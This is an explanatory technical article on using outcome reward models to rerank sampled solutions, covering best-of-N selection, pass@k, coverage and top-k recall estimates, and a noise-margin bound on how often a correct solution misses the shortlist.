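# Outcome reward models as rerankers: how ranking noise decides whether a correct solution reaches the top-k

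## Sampling many solutions and scoring them with an outcome reward model

An outcome reward model (ORM) is a learned model that takes a problem and a finished solution and returns one number, an estimate of how likely the solution is to be correct. Researchers use ORMs to train language models and to rerank solutions at inference time. Reranking can help because language models generate text by random sampling, so the same model writes different solutions to the same problem, and a model that usually gets a problem wrong may still get it right once in twenty tries. To find that correct solution, researchers sample many solutions, score each with the ORM, and keep the few with the highest scores. If they keep only the top solution and a wrong one outscores every correct one, the extra samples don't help.

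### One problem, five solutions

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) discusses a grade-school word problem about how much Tim saves by replacing a 60-dollar cable package with streaming. Netflix costs him 10 dollars a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost 10 dollars each, but he gets 20 percent off both by bundling them. The bundle costs 16 dollars and all the streaming costs 26, so he saves 34 dollars.

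Suppose a language model samples five solutions and an ORM scores them:

| Solution | Reasoning | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bundle at 8 dollars, as if "each" were not there | 42 | 0.999 |
| B | Correct | 34 | 0.97 |
| C | No discount | 30 | 0.41 |
| D | Correct | 34 | 0.88 |
| E | Discount on all three services | 36 | 0.15 |

Solution A and its score of 0.999, given by a conventional ORM, come from an example in Zhang and colleagues' paper. The other four rows are made up to fill out the pool.

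Here N, the number of sampled solutions, is 5, and sorting by score gives the order A, B, D, C, E. Keeping only the top solution (k = 1) gives A's wrong answer, 42 dollars, although two of the five solutions are right. Keeping the top two adds B, which has the right answer, but a later step must be able to tell B from A.

Keeping only the top solution goes by the name of best-of-N selection. For a problem x with sampled solutions y₁ to y_N, and r(x, y) for the score, best-of-N returns

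$$\hat{y} = \underset{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}}{\arg\max}\; r(x, y)$$

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses this definition and treats the solutions as independent draws from one distribution, which is accurate as long as the model answers the same prompt afresh each time. A shortlist of k solutions only needs one correct solution to succeed, and the probability of that is the top-k recall. Scoring doesn't add solutions to the pool, so if all five had been wrong, no ordering would have helped. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that this limit applies to evaluators of every kind.

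### How an ORM learns from final answers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set out the method in the form that later work copied. The idea of sampling and ranking was already around. They cite an earlier system for collaborative storytelling that learned from human preferences which continuation to pick, and a parallel project by Shen and colleagues in which a single model both wrote and ranked solutions to maths problems. The OpenAI group kept the two jobs in separate models and worked with solutions in ordinary English. For data they built GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps of arithmetic. About 7,500 of the problems served for training, which went as follows:

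1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model on the written solutions for two epochs, that is, two passes through the data. This model is the generator.
2. Sample 100 solutions from the generator for each training problem. Label a solution correct if its final answer matches the reference answer, and incorrect otherwise.
3. Train a second language model, the scorer, for one epoch to predict that label from the problem and the solution.

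Step two yields roughly 750,000 labelled solutions without anyone having to read them. Step one limits fine-tuning to two epochs because a reranker needs varied solutions to choose from. With longer fine-tuning, the generator's single best guess kept improving, but its solutions became more alike, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 tries fell.

The scorer is a language model with a small addition. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one special token in the vocabulary and took the scorer's prediction from the value the network assigns to that token. They fitted predictions to labels with a squared error, and found that cross-entropy, the loss most later ORMs use, made a negligible difference. For a score s between 0 and 1 and a label c (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), the cross-entropy loss is

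$$\ell(s, c) = -\left[\,c \log s + (1 - c)\log(1 - s)\,\right]$$

A wrong solution scored 0.5 has a cross-entropy loss of about 0.69, while one scored 0.999, as solution A was, has a loss of about 6.9, so confident mistakes weigh heavily in training. Averaged over many solutions, both loss functions are lowest when the score equals the actual share of correct solutions among those the scorer cannot distinguish.

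By default, Cobbe and colleagues' scorer predicts after every token whether the solution ends in the right answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their ORMs in much the same way and used the prediction at the last token as the score for the whole solution. For a new problem, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score. They could sample more, but accuracy stopped rising at about 400 samples and then fell.

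A solution that reaches the right number through wrong reasoning is still labeled correct. Both papers warn about these false positives. In an example from the appendix of Cobbe and colleagues' paper, the scorer gave a low score to a solution with a correct answer and a faulty explanation. That score counts as an error when measured against the label, although most teachers would agree with it.

A later variant trains on pairs. Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, sampled 128 programs for each programming problem, ran the tests, and matched programs that passed with programs that failed, up to six pairs per problem. For a passing program y⁺ and a failing one y⁻ their loss is

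$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big)$$

where σ here is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two scores enters the loss. Training of this kind works directly on the order of solutions to one problem, which is all that a reranker uses, and puts little pressure on what a score of 0.8 means in absolute terms.

### Scorers that write before they score

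The ORMs above are discriminative: problem and solution go in, a number comes out. A generative scorer produces text, and a rule turns the text into a number. In the simplest version that Zhang and colleagues describe, the prompt ends with the question of whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability the model assigns to the word "Yes". In the fuller version the model first writes out a step-by-step check of the solution. Since two runs can produce two different checks, Zhang and colleagues sample several, 32 by default, and average:

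$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_m)$$

Here v_m is the m-th written check and M is the number of checks. On Tim's problem, the written check recomputed the bundle at 16 dollars, marked the 8-dollar line as incorrect and ended in "No". The averaged score was 0.0015. Replacing 0.999 with this score in the table moves A from first to last and leaves the correct solution B on top. Zhang and colleagues picked this example to show their method at its best. In another of their examples, the wrong solution contains an algebra error in the equation of a line. The discriminative scorer gives it 0.827 and the generative one gives it 0.438, which is correctly below one half but not a firm rejection.

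A generative scorer needs written checks to learn from. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method: prompt a general language model to write checks, discard those whose verdict contradicts the final-answer label, and fine-tune on the rest. The outcome label therefore still influences training, but indirectly. The filter is weak because a guessed verdict agrees with the label half the time, so Zhang and colleagues also gave the model that wrote the checks a reference solution to compare against. Generative scoring takes more computation than discriminative scoring, because a discriminative scorer needs only one pass over each solution, while a generative one has to write a full check M times.

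Scorers from 2025 and 2026 include both kinds, and many of them judge software agents, which are language models that edit code and run commands over many steps. *SWE-RM* (2025) presents a model that rates an agent's attempt without running tests. It has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. The scorer in *SWE-Master* (2026) was trained on real test reports and simulates the report for each candidate patch three times. *AgentV-RL* (2026) trains its scorer by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when the verdict matches the true label and −1 when it does not.

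In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) score attempts without training a reward model. They prompt a general model to grade each attempt on a 20-level scale and compute the mean grade, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each level. They then average this score over repeated gradings and separate criteria. Using the mean matters for ranking because taking only the most likely grade produced ties in 27 percent of comparisons on their benchmark of command-line tasks, and tied attempts are ordered by chance. The grader is not strictly an ORM, because it was not trained on outcome labels for this purpose, but it is used the same way in the pipeline.

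### Neighbouring methods and a confusing word

A process reward model (PRM) scores the steps of a solution. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares PRMs with ORMs, calling them process-supervised and outcome-supervised reward models. In that paper's set-up, the two differ only in their labels. The ORM also makes a prediction after each step, but it always predicts whether the final answer is correct. For the PRM, human annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution, and every step from that point on counted as incorrect. Such labels are expensive, and Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 of them across 75,000 solutions. A PRM can also rerank solutions if a rule combines the step scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, while Lee and colleagues take the smallest. The choice matters, since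 ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60 by the first rule and 0.95 by the second.

Preference reward models learn from people's choices between two responses, and their scores represent helpfulness or general quality. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the term "reward model" in this sense, as a learned proxy for human preferences. The term "outcome-based" can also cover these models. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies it to any reward model that gives a completed response a single score, and adds that such rewards typically come from human preference data. The loss function doesn't determine which kind a model is either. Orlanski and colleagues use a pairwise loss that is standard in preference modelling, where it is called Bradley–Terry. Their model is still an ORM because a test suite, rather than human judgment, determined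 which program in each pair was better.

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most common final answer among the N solutions and uses no scorer. For Tim's problem that is 34, with two votes against one each for 42, 30 and 36, so voting succeeds where best-of-N failed. Uesato and colleagues point out that voting needs final answers that match exactly, and that two correct programs or proofs seldom do. Voting also misses rare successes. A right answer that turns up once in 100 samples loses to any wrong answer that turns up twice, whereas a good scorer can still rank the right answer first. Uesato and colleagues mostly combined voting with scoring by adding up the scores of the solutions behind each final answer, which in the table gives 34 a total of 1.85 against 0.999 for 42.

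All of these are guesses about correctness. The oracle check is the ground-truth test, such as a comparison with the reference answer or a run of the hidden tests. The literature uses "verifier" for both. Cobbe et al. and Zhang et al. use it for the learned scorer. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) uses it for the oracle check and calls the scorer a reward model. Orlanski et al. use it for both in the same paper, describing the full test suite as the strongest verifier and the ORM as another. A claim that more samples help "given a verifier" can therefore refer to a perfect test or a fallible model, and it is worth checking which before believing the claim.

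### Why rank when an oracle check exists

If the oracle check were free and always at hand, nobody would need a scorer: run the check on all N solutions and keep one that passes. Often the check is expensive. Dughmi and colleagues write the cost of solving one problem as

$$J = c_{\text{rew}} N_{\text{rew}} + c_{\text{ver}} N_{\text{ver}}$$

where the first term pays for generating and scoring solutions and the second for running the oracle check on some of them. Take 100 solutions at a cost of 1 each and a check that costs 50. Checking everything comes to 5,100, and checking the top five comes to 350, a fine saving if one of those five is correct. In code generation the check is a test suite, and Orlanski and colleagues argue that with hundreds or thousands of candidate programs the running of tests becomes the bottleneck.

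Contest rules can also limit how many solutions can be checked. The International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, allows 50 submissions per problem. For the 2024 contest, OpenAI's system o1-ioi sampled 10,000 solutions for each subtask of a problem, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), so fewer than one in 200 could be submitted to the official grader. The system grouped programs that gave identical outputs and ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and results on public and machine-written tests. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes a system under the same limit that used a much cruder signal, ordering the solutions within each group by the length of their reasoning.

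Sometimes no oracle check is available when the answer is due. A benchmark has hidden tests, but a programmer who asks for a bug fix usually has only the tests already in the project. Anthropic worked under that restriction for the "high compute" results it published with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It sampled several patches in parallel, discarded those that broke the visible tests, and let an internal scoring model choose among the rest, with no information from the hidden tests. Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose are even harder to check because they have no final number to compare with a reference, so *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a language model to judge them. Without an oracle check, someone else still has to choose from a shortlist, and under best-of-N the user gets whichever answer the scorer ranks first.

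## Pass@k, coverage and top-k recall

A scorer's hit rate is hard to judge by itself. Finding a correct solution for 60 percent of problems is excellent if only 62 percent of the pools contained one, and worthless if random picks would have done as well. Researchers therefore compare three probabilities. Each is the chance that a set of solutions to one problem includes at least one correct solution, and they differ in the set:

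- pass@k takes k solutions at random;
- coverage, or pass@N, takes all N;
- top-k recall takes the k solutions with the highest scores out of N.

Write p for the probability that a single solution passes the oracle check. If the solutions are independent draws, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{coverage} = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

Top-k recall cannot be calculated from p alone because it also depends on the scorer. When k = 1, it equals best-of-N accuracy. The word "recall" is looser here than in document search, where it usually means the share of all relevant documents that a search finds.

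Coverage on a benchmark has to be calculated for each problem first and then averaged. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an example from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solves a MATH problem 27 percent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would cover 96 percent of them. Averaging the coverage calculated for each problem gives only 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 sampled problems.

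### Estimating pass@k from a pool

Nobody knows p exactly, so pass@k needs an estimate. The usual one comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex and a benchmark of 164 Python problems called HumanEval. Earlier researchers had generated exactly k programs per problem and recorded whether any of them passed the tests, which gives a noisy result. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed, and computed

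$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The denominator counts the ways to choose k solutions from the pool of N, and the numerator counts the choices that contain only wrong ones. If the pool has fewer than k wrong solutions, every choice includes a correct one, so the numerator is zero and the estimate is 1.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many pools equals the true pass@k. Any particular k solutions in the pool are k independent draws, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction in the formula averages this event over every possible choice of k, and averaging leaves the expected value unchanged. Chen and colleagues prove the same thing by summing over the possible values of c, which follows a binomial distribution. The sum simplifies because of the identity

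$$\binom{N}{c}\binom{N-c}{k} = \binom{N}{k}\binom{N-k}{c}$$

After this substitution, (1 − p)^k factors out, and the remaining terms are the probabilities of a binomial distribution with N − k trials, which add up to 1.

Estimating p by c/N and putting that into 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average, because it is equivalent to drawing from the pool with replacement, where the same wrong solution can turn up twice. With ten solutions, one of them correct, and k = 10, the formula gives 65 percent, even though the ten solutions include a correct one. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remains even when N is more than five times k.

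### What a ranking without information achieves

If the scorer assigns random numbers, every set of k solutions is equally likely to be the shortlist, and the share of those sets with at least one correct solution is exactly the estimator above. So a scorer with no information has a top-k recall equal to pass@k. Sorting the solutions by when they were generated gives the same recall on average, as does any other order unrelated to which solutions are correct.

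Take a pool of N = 100 solutions of which c = 3 are correct, and a shortlist of k = 10. Most of the factors in the two binomial coefficients cancel, leaving

$$\text{pass@}10 = 1 - \frac{90 \cdot 89 \cdot 88}{100 \cdot 99 \cdot 98} \approx 0.27$$

Coverage is 100 percent because the pool contains correct solutions. Top-10 recall can be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the scorer. The table shows top-10 recall for six hypothetical scorers.

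| What the scorer does with the 100 solutions | Top-1 recall | Top-10 recall |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the 3 correct ones first | 100% | 100% |
| Puts 80 wrong ones last, orders the rest at random | 15% | 89% |
| Puts 50 wrong ones last, orders the rest at random | 6% | 50% |
| Orders everything at random | 3% | 27% |
| Puts 5 wrong ones first, orders the rest at random | 0% | 15% |
| Puts 10 wrong ones first | 0% | 0% |

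The scorer in the third row is poor by most standards. It identifies about half of the wrong solutions and gives no information about the others, yet it nearly doubles the recall of a random shortlist. In the fifth row, five wrong solutions always score highly, as solution A did in the cable-package problem. They take up half the shortlist, so recall falls below pass@10 even though the scorer ranks the other 95 at random.

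Some scorers used in practice also fall below the random baseline. Chen and colleagues ranked programs by the probability that Codex gave them. Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token beat a random choice, but choosing by the summed log-probability could do slightly worse than random. Each extra token lowers the sum, so ranking by the sum favours short programs.

### Two meanings of "oracle pass@k"

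Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* that when an ORM ranks N solutions, its pass@k "closely tracks the oracle pass@k". The strength of this result depends on how many solutions the oracle checks. If it checks k random solutions, the oracle pass@k in the example is 27 percent, and a scorer that assigns random numbers matches it. If it checks all N, the oracle pass@k is the coverage, which is 100 percent here, and a scorer that comes close to it almost always puts a correct solution in the top k.

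Wang and colleagues' derivation supports the second reading. They say the two quantities differ only when the ranking leaves every correct solution off the shortlist, and they bound the probability of this assuming that correct solutions have clearly higher underlying quality. But elsewhere in the same appendix, they define pass@k for their experiments as the success rate with k submissions in total, which is the first reading. Such a claim is informative only if N and k are given, preferably along with both pass@k and coverage for the same pools.

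### Why selection cannot exceed coverage

Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, write out the argument for the ceiling. Let Y(y) be 1 if solution y is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A selector returns some ŷ from the pool, so for every problem

$$Y(\hat{y}) \le \max_{i} Y(y_i)$$

Averaging the inequality over problems shows that the selector's accuracy is at most the coverage. Because the inequality holds for each pool separately, this result doesn't require solutions to be independent or the scorer's errors to be random. The same argument applies to shortlists.

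A better scorer can get closer to this ceiling, but only new solutions can raise it. Tomihari and Ichikawa's method uses the scorer's criticisms to generate up to three more candidates: repaired versions of the top two solutions and one fresh attempt. It beat selection from the fixed pool in nine of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and it solved some programming problems for which every original candidate was wrong. These results are consistent with the inequality because the final choice comes from a different pool.

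Coverage is also only as reliable as the oracle check behind it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found unreliable tests in two coding benchmarks. In SWE-bench Lite, a set of bug fixes from real software projects, 11.3 percent of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same program on different runs. In CodeContests, a set of competition problems, 35 of 122 problems had reference solutions that failed the benchmark's own tests. Tests can also pass wrong programs, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* argues that these false positives cap the accuracy of a system that resamples until a program passes, however much computation it uses.

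### The gap between generating and selecting

In 2021, Chen and colleagues reported that Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on standalone functions, solved 37.7 percent of HumanEval problems when it generated one program per problem. With 100 programs per problem, its coverage was 77.5 percent, but choosing the program with the highest average log-probability solved only 44.5 percent.

Brown and colleagues then measured the gap at much larger N. They sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem on five maths and coding benchmarks and found that coverage kept rising. For most models and tasks it roughly followed

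$$\log(\text{coverage}) \approx a N^b$$

with constants a and b fitted to each curve. Where an oracle check could pick the answer, all of this growth counted. On SWE-bench Lite an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek went from 15.9 percent of problems solved with one attempt to 56 percent with 250, when the best single-attempt system stood at 43 percent.

Maths word problems lack such a check, so Brown and colleagues tried majority voting, best-of-N with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9 percent with 100 samples to 98.44 percent with 10,000. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most went from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. Voting was bound to miss the rare correct answers that the extra samples add, but a good scorer could have found them. The experiment used a general reward model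 chosen for its rank on a public leaderboard, so its failure is weaker evidence against an ORM trained on correctness labels for this kind of problem.

Iyengar went back to the same samples in 2026 and again found majority voting stuck, near 43 percent, while coverage reaches 98 percent. Since the samples are the same, this confirms the calculation more than the phenomenon. Iyengar's contribution is to treat success as a product,

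$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{a correct solution exists}) \times P(\text{it is selected} \mid \text{it exists})$$

On MATH, the first factor is 0.98, so the second is about 0.44. Voting therefore returns a wrong answer on more than half of the problems where the pool contains a correct one.

### How much of the gap a selector recovers

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, put the selector's accuracy on a scale whose zero is a single attempt and whose top is coverage. They call the result oracle-gap recovery:

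$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the selector} - \text{pass@}1}{\text{coverage} - \text{pass@}1}$$

Their main test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, with eight attempts per task by GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. A single attempt solved 67.0 percent of the tasks, and at least one of the eight was correct on 79.0 percent. A selector built from language models, which first filters out suspect patches and then compares the rest in pairs, reached 76.4 percent, recovering 9.4 points of the 12-point gap, or 78.3 percent. Of the tasks it still failed, 89 percent had no correct patch in the pool, so better ranking could have helped with only the other 11 percent. The selector recovered 85 percent of the gap on the hardest MATH problems and 77 percent on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K.

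These results are much better than those from 2021 and 2024. By the same formula, Codex-S recovers 17 percent, and the method that gained most in Brown and colleagues' MATH experiment recovers about 20 percent at 10,000 samples. Part of the difference comes from pool size. Eight attempts leave fewer wrong solutions for the selector to pick by mistake and a smaller gap to close. The MATH method recovers more at 100 samples, about 24 percent, although its accuracy is slightly lower than at 10,000. The ratio also becomes unstable when the gap is small. The 67.0 percent in the software test comes from a separate run with one attempt per task, and if the true figure were 68, recovery would drop from 78 to 76 percent.

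In their cleanest comparison, Sunkaraneni and colleagues used a fixed pool of patches from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, so coverage stayed at 79.2 percent. When the language model that compared the patches could also look at the surrounding code, accuracy rose from 67.0 to 69.6 percent and recovery from 24 to 40 percent. They also report cases in which the comparisons favored incorrect patches, making selection worse than no selection and recovery negative.

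Pass@k is the natural zero point for scoring a shortlist, because a random shortlist already achieves it. On this scale, the scorer in the table that ranks 50 wrong solutions last recovers 31 percent of the gap, and the one that ranks five wrong solutions first recovers −17 percent.

### The objection from guessing

With unlimited samples, any model that gives the correct answer even a tiny probability reaches 100 percent coverage. This is a problem when there are few possible answers. Random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question gives a pass@10 of 94 percent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a maths test set with only 30 different answers, on which a model without the reasoning training under study reached a pass@k of 100 percent after 8,192 tries.

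Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, tested the objection on Brown and colleagues' MATH samples. Their baseline gives every problem the same k guesses, the most common answers in the training set, and covers a problem if one of them is right. With k = 1,000, it covers 73 percent of the problems, while 1,000 samples from Llama-3-70B, a larger model than the one above, cover 97 percent. Ten samples from Llama-3-70B followed by 990 of the baseline's guesses cover 91 percent. The Pythia models, which are open and much weaker, all did worse than the baseline. Yona and colleagues then read ten solutions in which the strongest Pythia model had reached the right answer, and found wrong reasoning in nine of them.

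Brown and colleagues had anticipated this worry and graded 105 correct solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K problems. The reasoning was sound in more than 90 percent of them. On problems the model solved at most a tenth of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, one was not, and the other three belonged to a problem with a wrong reference answer. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerned a weak model on hard problems, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct is fairly capable and GSM8K problems are easy. Rare correct answers by capable models on hard problems fall between these two cases, and 15 solutions to five grade-school problems are little evidence about them.

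Researchers who compare models by pass@k take various precautions. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice benchmarks out of its pass@k curves, and *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends k between 2 and 32. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses k up to 256 but reports the whole curve, because further training can raise pass@1 while lowering coverage. Programs and proofs are harder to guess than numerical answers. One of the smallest Pythia models reached 57 percent coverage on MATH with 10,000 samples, while no Pythia model solved any CodeContests problem with the same number of samples. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training, but lucky guesses on MATH would produce the same contrast.

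The objection means coverage can be an unfair target for a reranker, because it counts lucky guesses that a good scorer should score low. Such guesses probably explain some of the gap between 43 and 98 percent on MATH. They can't explain all of it, because ten samples leave little room for guessing and already cover 61 percent of the problems, 18 points more than majority voting solves with thousands of samples.

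## A score with noise around a latent quality, and the top-k bound

A reranker's top-k recall can't exceed coverage, and the scorer's errors determine how far below coverage it falls. The simplest model of those errors treats each score as a true value plus a random error, like a reading from a bathroom scale. In an appendix to their study of sampling diversity, published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, Wang and colleagues use this model to derive a limit on how often the top k solutions leave out the correct one.

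### The model and its two assumptions

Take one problem and a fixed pool of N solutions. Wang and colleagues write the score of a solution s as

$$R(s) = \mu(s) + \varepsilon_s$$

Here μ(s) is the latent quality, the score that s would get without noise, and ε_s is the noise, which averages zero. They assume that the noise terms of different solutions are independent draws from one distribution, with tails no heavier than those of a bell curve of width σ. They also assume a margin. Some correct solution s* has a latent quality at least γ above that of every incorrect solution:

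$$\mu(s^{*}) \ge \max_{\tilde{s}\ \text{incorrect}} \mu(\tilde{s}) + \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both γ and σ by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the ratio γ/σ matters.

In the cable-package problem, suppose that the two correct solutions have a latent quality of 0.9, the best wrong one has 0.6, and σ is 0.1. The margin is then 0.3, or 3σ, and a wrong solution gets ahead of a correct one only if their noise terms differ by at least 0.3 in its favour. But with these numbers, solution A would need noise of about +0.4 to score 0.999. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is that high only about once in 30,000 draws. More plausibly, the noise is wider or A's latent quality is high. If A's latent quality is high, there is no margin and the theorem doesn't apply.

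Latent quality μ differs from correctness. If a scorer reliably overrates a certain kind of mistake, that overrating is part of μ, so it remains whatever value the noise takes.

The meaning of the noise depends on the scorer. A generative scorer that samples its written checks can give the same solution different scores, so μ is the expected score over repeated scorings. A discriminative ORM gives the same solution the same score every time, so its noise must instead represent scoring quirks that vary from one solution to the next, and the modeller chooses how to divide the score between μ and ε.

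Other papers use similar models. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) gives all correct answers to a prompt one latent value and all incorrect answers another, a distance s apart, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The ratio s/σ, which corresponds to γ/σ, determines how accurate the reward model is and can differ from prompt to prompt. In a stricter version from the same paper, the noise is uniform and never exceeds half of s, so a wrong answer cannot outrank a correct one. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) adds exponentially distributed noise to the oracle reward, for a true-or-false question with unlimited samples. Best-of-N then always succeeds when there is very little noise, but succeeds no more often than a single sample when the noise is much larger than the reward.

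The margin assumption is much older than language models. Statisticians study how to pick the best of several options, such as competing system designs, from noisy measurements. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) recounts that Bechhofer introduced the "indifference zone", the smallest difference worth detecting, in 1954. A selection method had to find the best option only when all the others were worse by at least that much. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *On The Asymptotic Efficiency of Selection Procedures for Independent Gaussian Populations* (2017) points out that no amount of measuring can distinguish options with equal means.

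### Noise with sub-Gaussian tails

The technical name for the condition on the tails is "sub-Gaussian". According to the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), a random variable ε is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ² if its mean is zero and, for every real number λ,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda \varepsilon}\right] \le e^{\sigma^2 \lambda^2 / 2}$$

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the two sides are equal, so the variance proxy equals the variance. For other distributions, the proxy can be larger.

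The condition looks odd, but it is a convenient way to limit large deviations. The quantity e^{λε} becomes enormous when ε is large, so if its average is small, ε cannot be large very often. More exactly, e^{λε} is at least e^{λt} whenever ε is at least t, and therefore for any positive λ

$$\Pr[\varepsilon \ge t] \le e^{-\lambda t}\, \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda \varepsilon}\right] \le e^{-\lambda t + \sigma^2\lambda^2/2}$$

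The right-hand side is smallest at λ = t/σ², which gives

$$\Pr[\varepsilon \ge t] \le e^{-t^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

This argument is called a Chernoff bound.

Any mean-zero noise confined to an interval of length L is sub-Gaussian with σ = L/2, by Hoeffding's lemma, which the notes prove. An ORM whose scores lie between 0 and 1 therefore satisfies the condition with σ = 1/2. But the margin γ on that scale can't exceed 1, so γ/σ can't exceed 2, and with 100 solutions the top-k bound stays above 1 unless the shortlist has at least 37 places. For the bound to be useful, the noise has to be much narrower than the scale allows.

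Unbounded scores may fail the condition. Laplace noise is the standard example, because its probability of deviating by more than t falls like e^{−t} instead of e^{−t²/2}. *Whether or Where?* (2026) warns that with even heavier tails, extreme scores reflect the noise more than the reward.

### The proof in three steps

**One wrong solution.** Let s̃ be an incorrect solution. It outranks s* if its score is at least as high. Its latent quality is at least γ lower, so its noise has to exceed the noise of s* by γ or more:

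$$Z = \varepsilon_{\tilde{s}} - \varepsilon_{s^{*}} \ge \gamma$$

The two noise terms are independent, so the average of e^{λZ} is the product of two averages. Each is at most e^{σ²λ²/2}, and the product is at most e^{σ²λ²}. That makes Z sub-Gaussian with variance proxy 2σ². Putting 2σ² in place of σ² in the tail bound yields

$$\Pr[R(\tilde{s}) \ge R(s^{*})] \le e^{-\gamma^2/(4\sigma^2)}$$

At γ/σ = 4 this is e^{−4}, or 1.8 percent.

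**All the wrong solutions.** Let X be the number of incorrect solutions that outrank s*. The expected value of X is the sum of the individual probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. There are at most N − 1 incorrect solutions, so

$$\mathbb{E}[X] \le (N-1)\, e^{-\gamma^2/(4\sigma^2)}$$

With 100 solutions and γ/σ = 4, that comes to 1.8 solutions on average.

**The shortlist.** If no correct solution makes the top k, then k wrong ones fill it, and every one of them outranks s*. A miss therefore requires X to be at least k. If X reached k with probability q, its average would have to be at least kq. Turned around, this is Markov's inequality, which says that the probability is at most E[X]/k. Hence

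$$\Pr[\text{no correct solution in the top } k] \le \frac{N-1}{k}\, e^{-\gamma^2/(4\sigma^2)}$$

For the same 100 solutions and a shortlist of ten, the chance of a miss is at most 18 percent.

The model assumes more independence than the proof uses. The proof relies only on independence between s* and each wrong solution separately, so the result still holds if the wrong solutions' noise is correlated.

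This probability accounts only for noise in a pool that contains s*. Top-k recall also depends on coverage. If every pool with a correct solution has the margin and the bound is 5 percent, recall is at least 0.95 times coverage, or about 93 percent when coverage is 98 percent.

The version for k = 1 is a textbook result. *Symphony-Coord* (2026), a paper about routing tasks to the most suitable of several AI agents, calls it "classical" and proves it in a slightly sharper form, with each inferior option keeping its own gap. Writing Δ_j for the distance between the best option and option j, the chance of choosing the wrong one is at most

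$$\sum_{j} e^{-\Delta_j^2/(4\sigma^2)}$$

The same sum can replace the estimate of E[X] in the second step, for a shortlist of any length. Suppose five of 99 wrong solutions lie 4σ below the correct one and the other 94 lie 8σ below it. The sum is then 0.09, almost all of it from the five closer solutions, while the cruder estimate is 1.8. The bound for a shortlist of ten therefore drops from 18 percent to 0.9 percent. Using the sum requires knowing or estimating all the gaps instead of only the smallest.

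### How large a margin the bound asks for

Someone who wants a miss rate of at most δ can set the bound equal to δ and solve for the margin. Taking logarithms gives

$$\frac{\gamma}{\sigma} \ge 2\sqrt{\ln\frac{N-1}{k\,\delta}}$$

For 100 solutions and a miss rate of 5 percent, the required margin is 4.6 units of noise for a shortlist of ten and 5.5 if only the top solution counts. For 10,000 solutions and a shortlist of ten, it is 6.3.

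The requirement grows slowly because N and k appear only inside a logarithm, which is itself inside a square root. A pool a hundred times larger needs a margin only 37 percent larger. These comparisons hold γ fixed, but the margin is the gap between the correct solution and the best incorrect one in the pool, and a larger pool may well contain a better incorrect solution.

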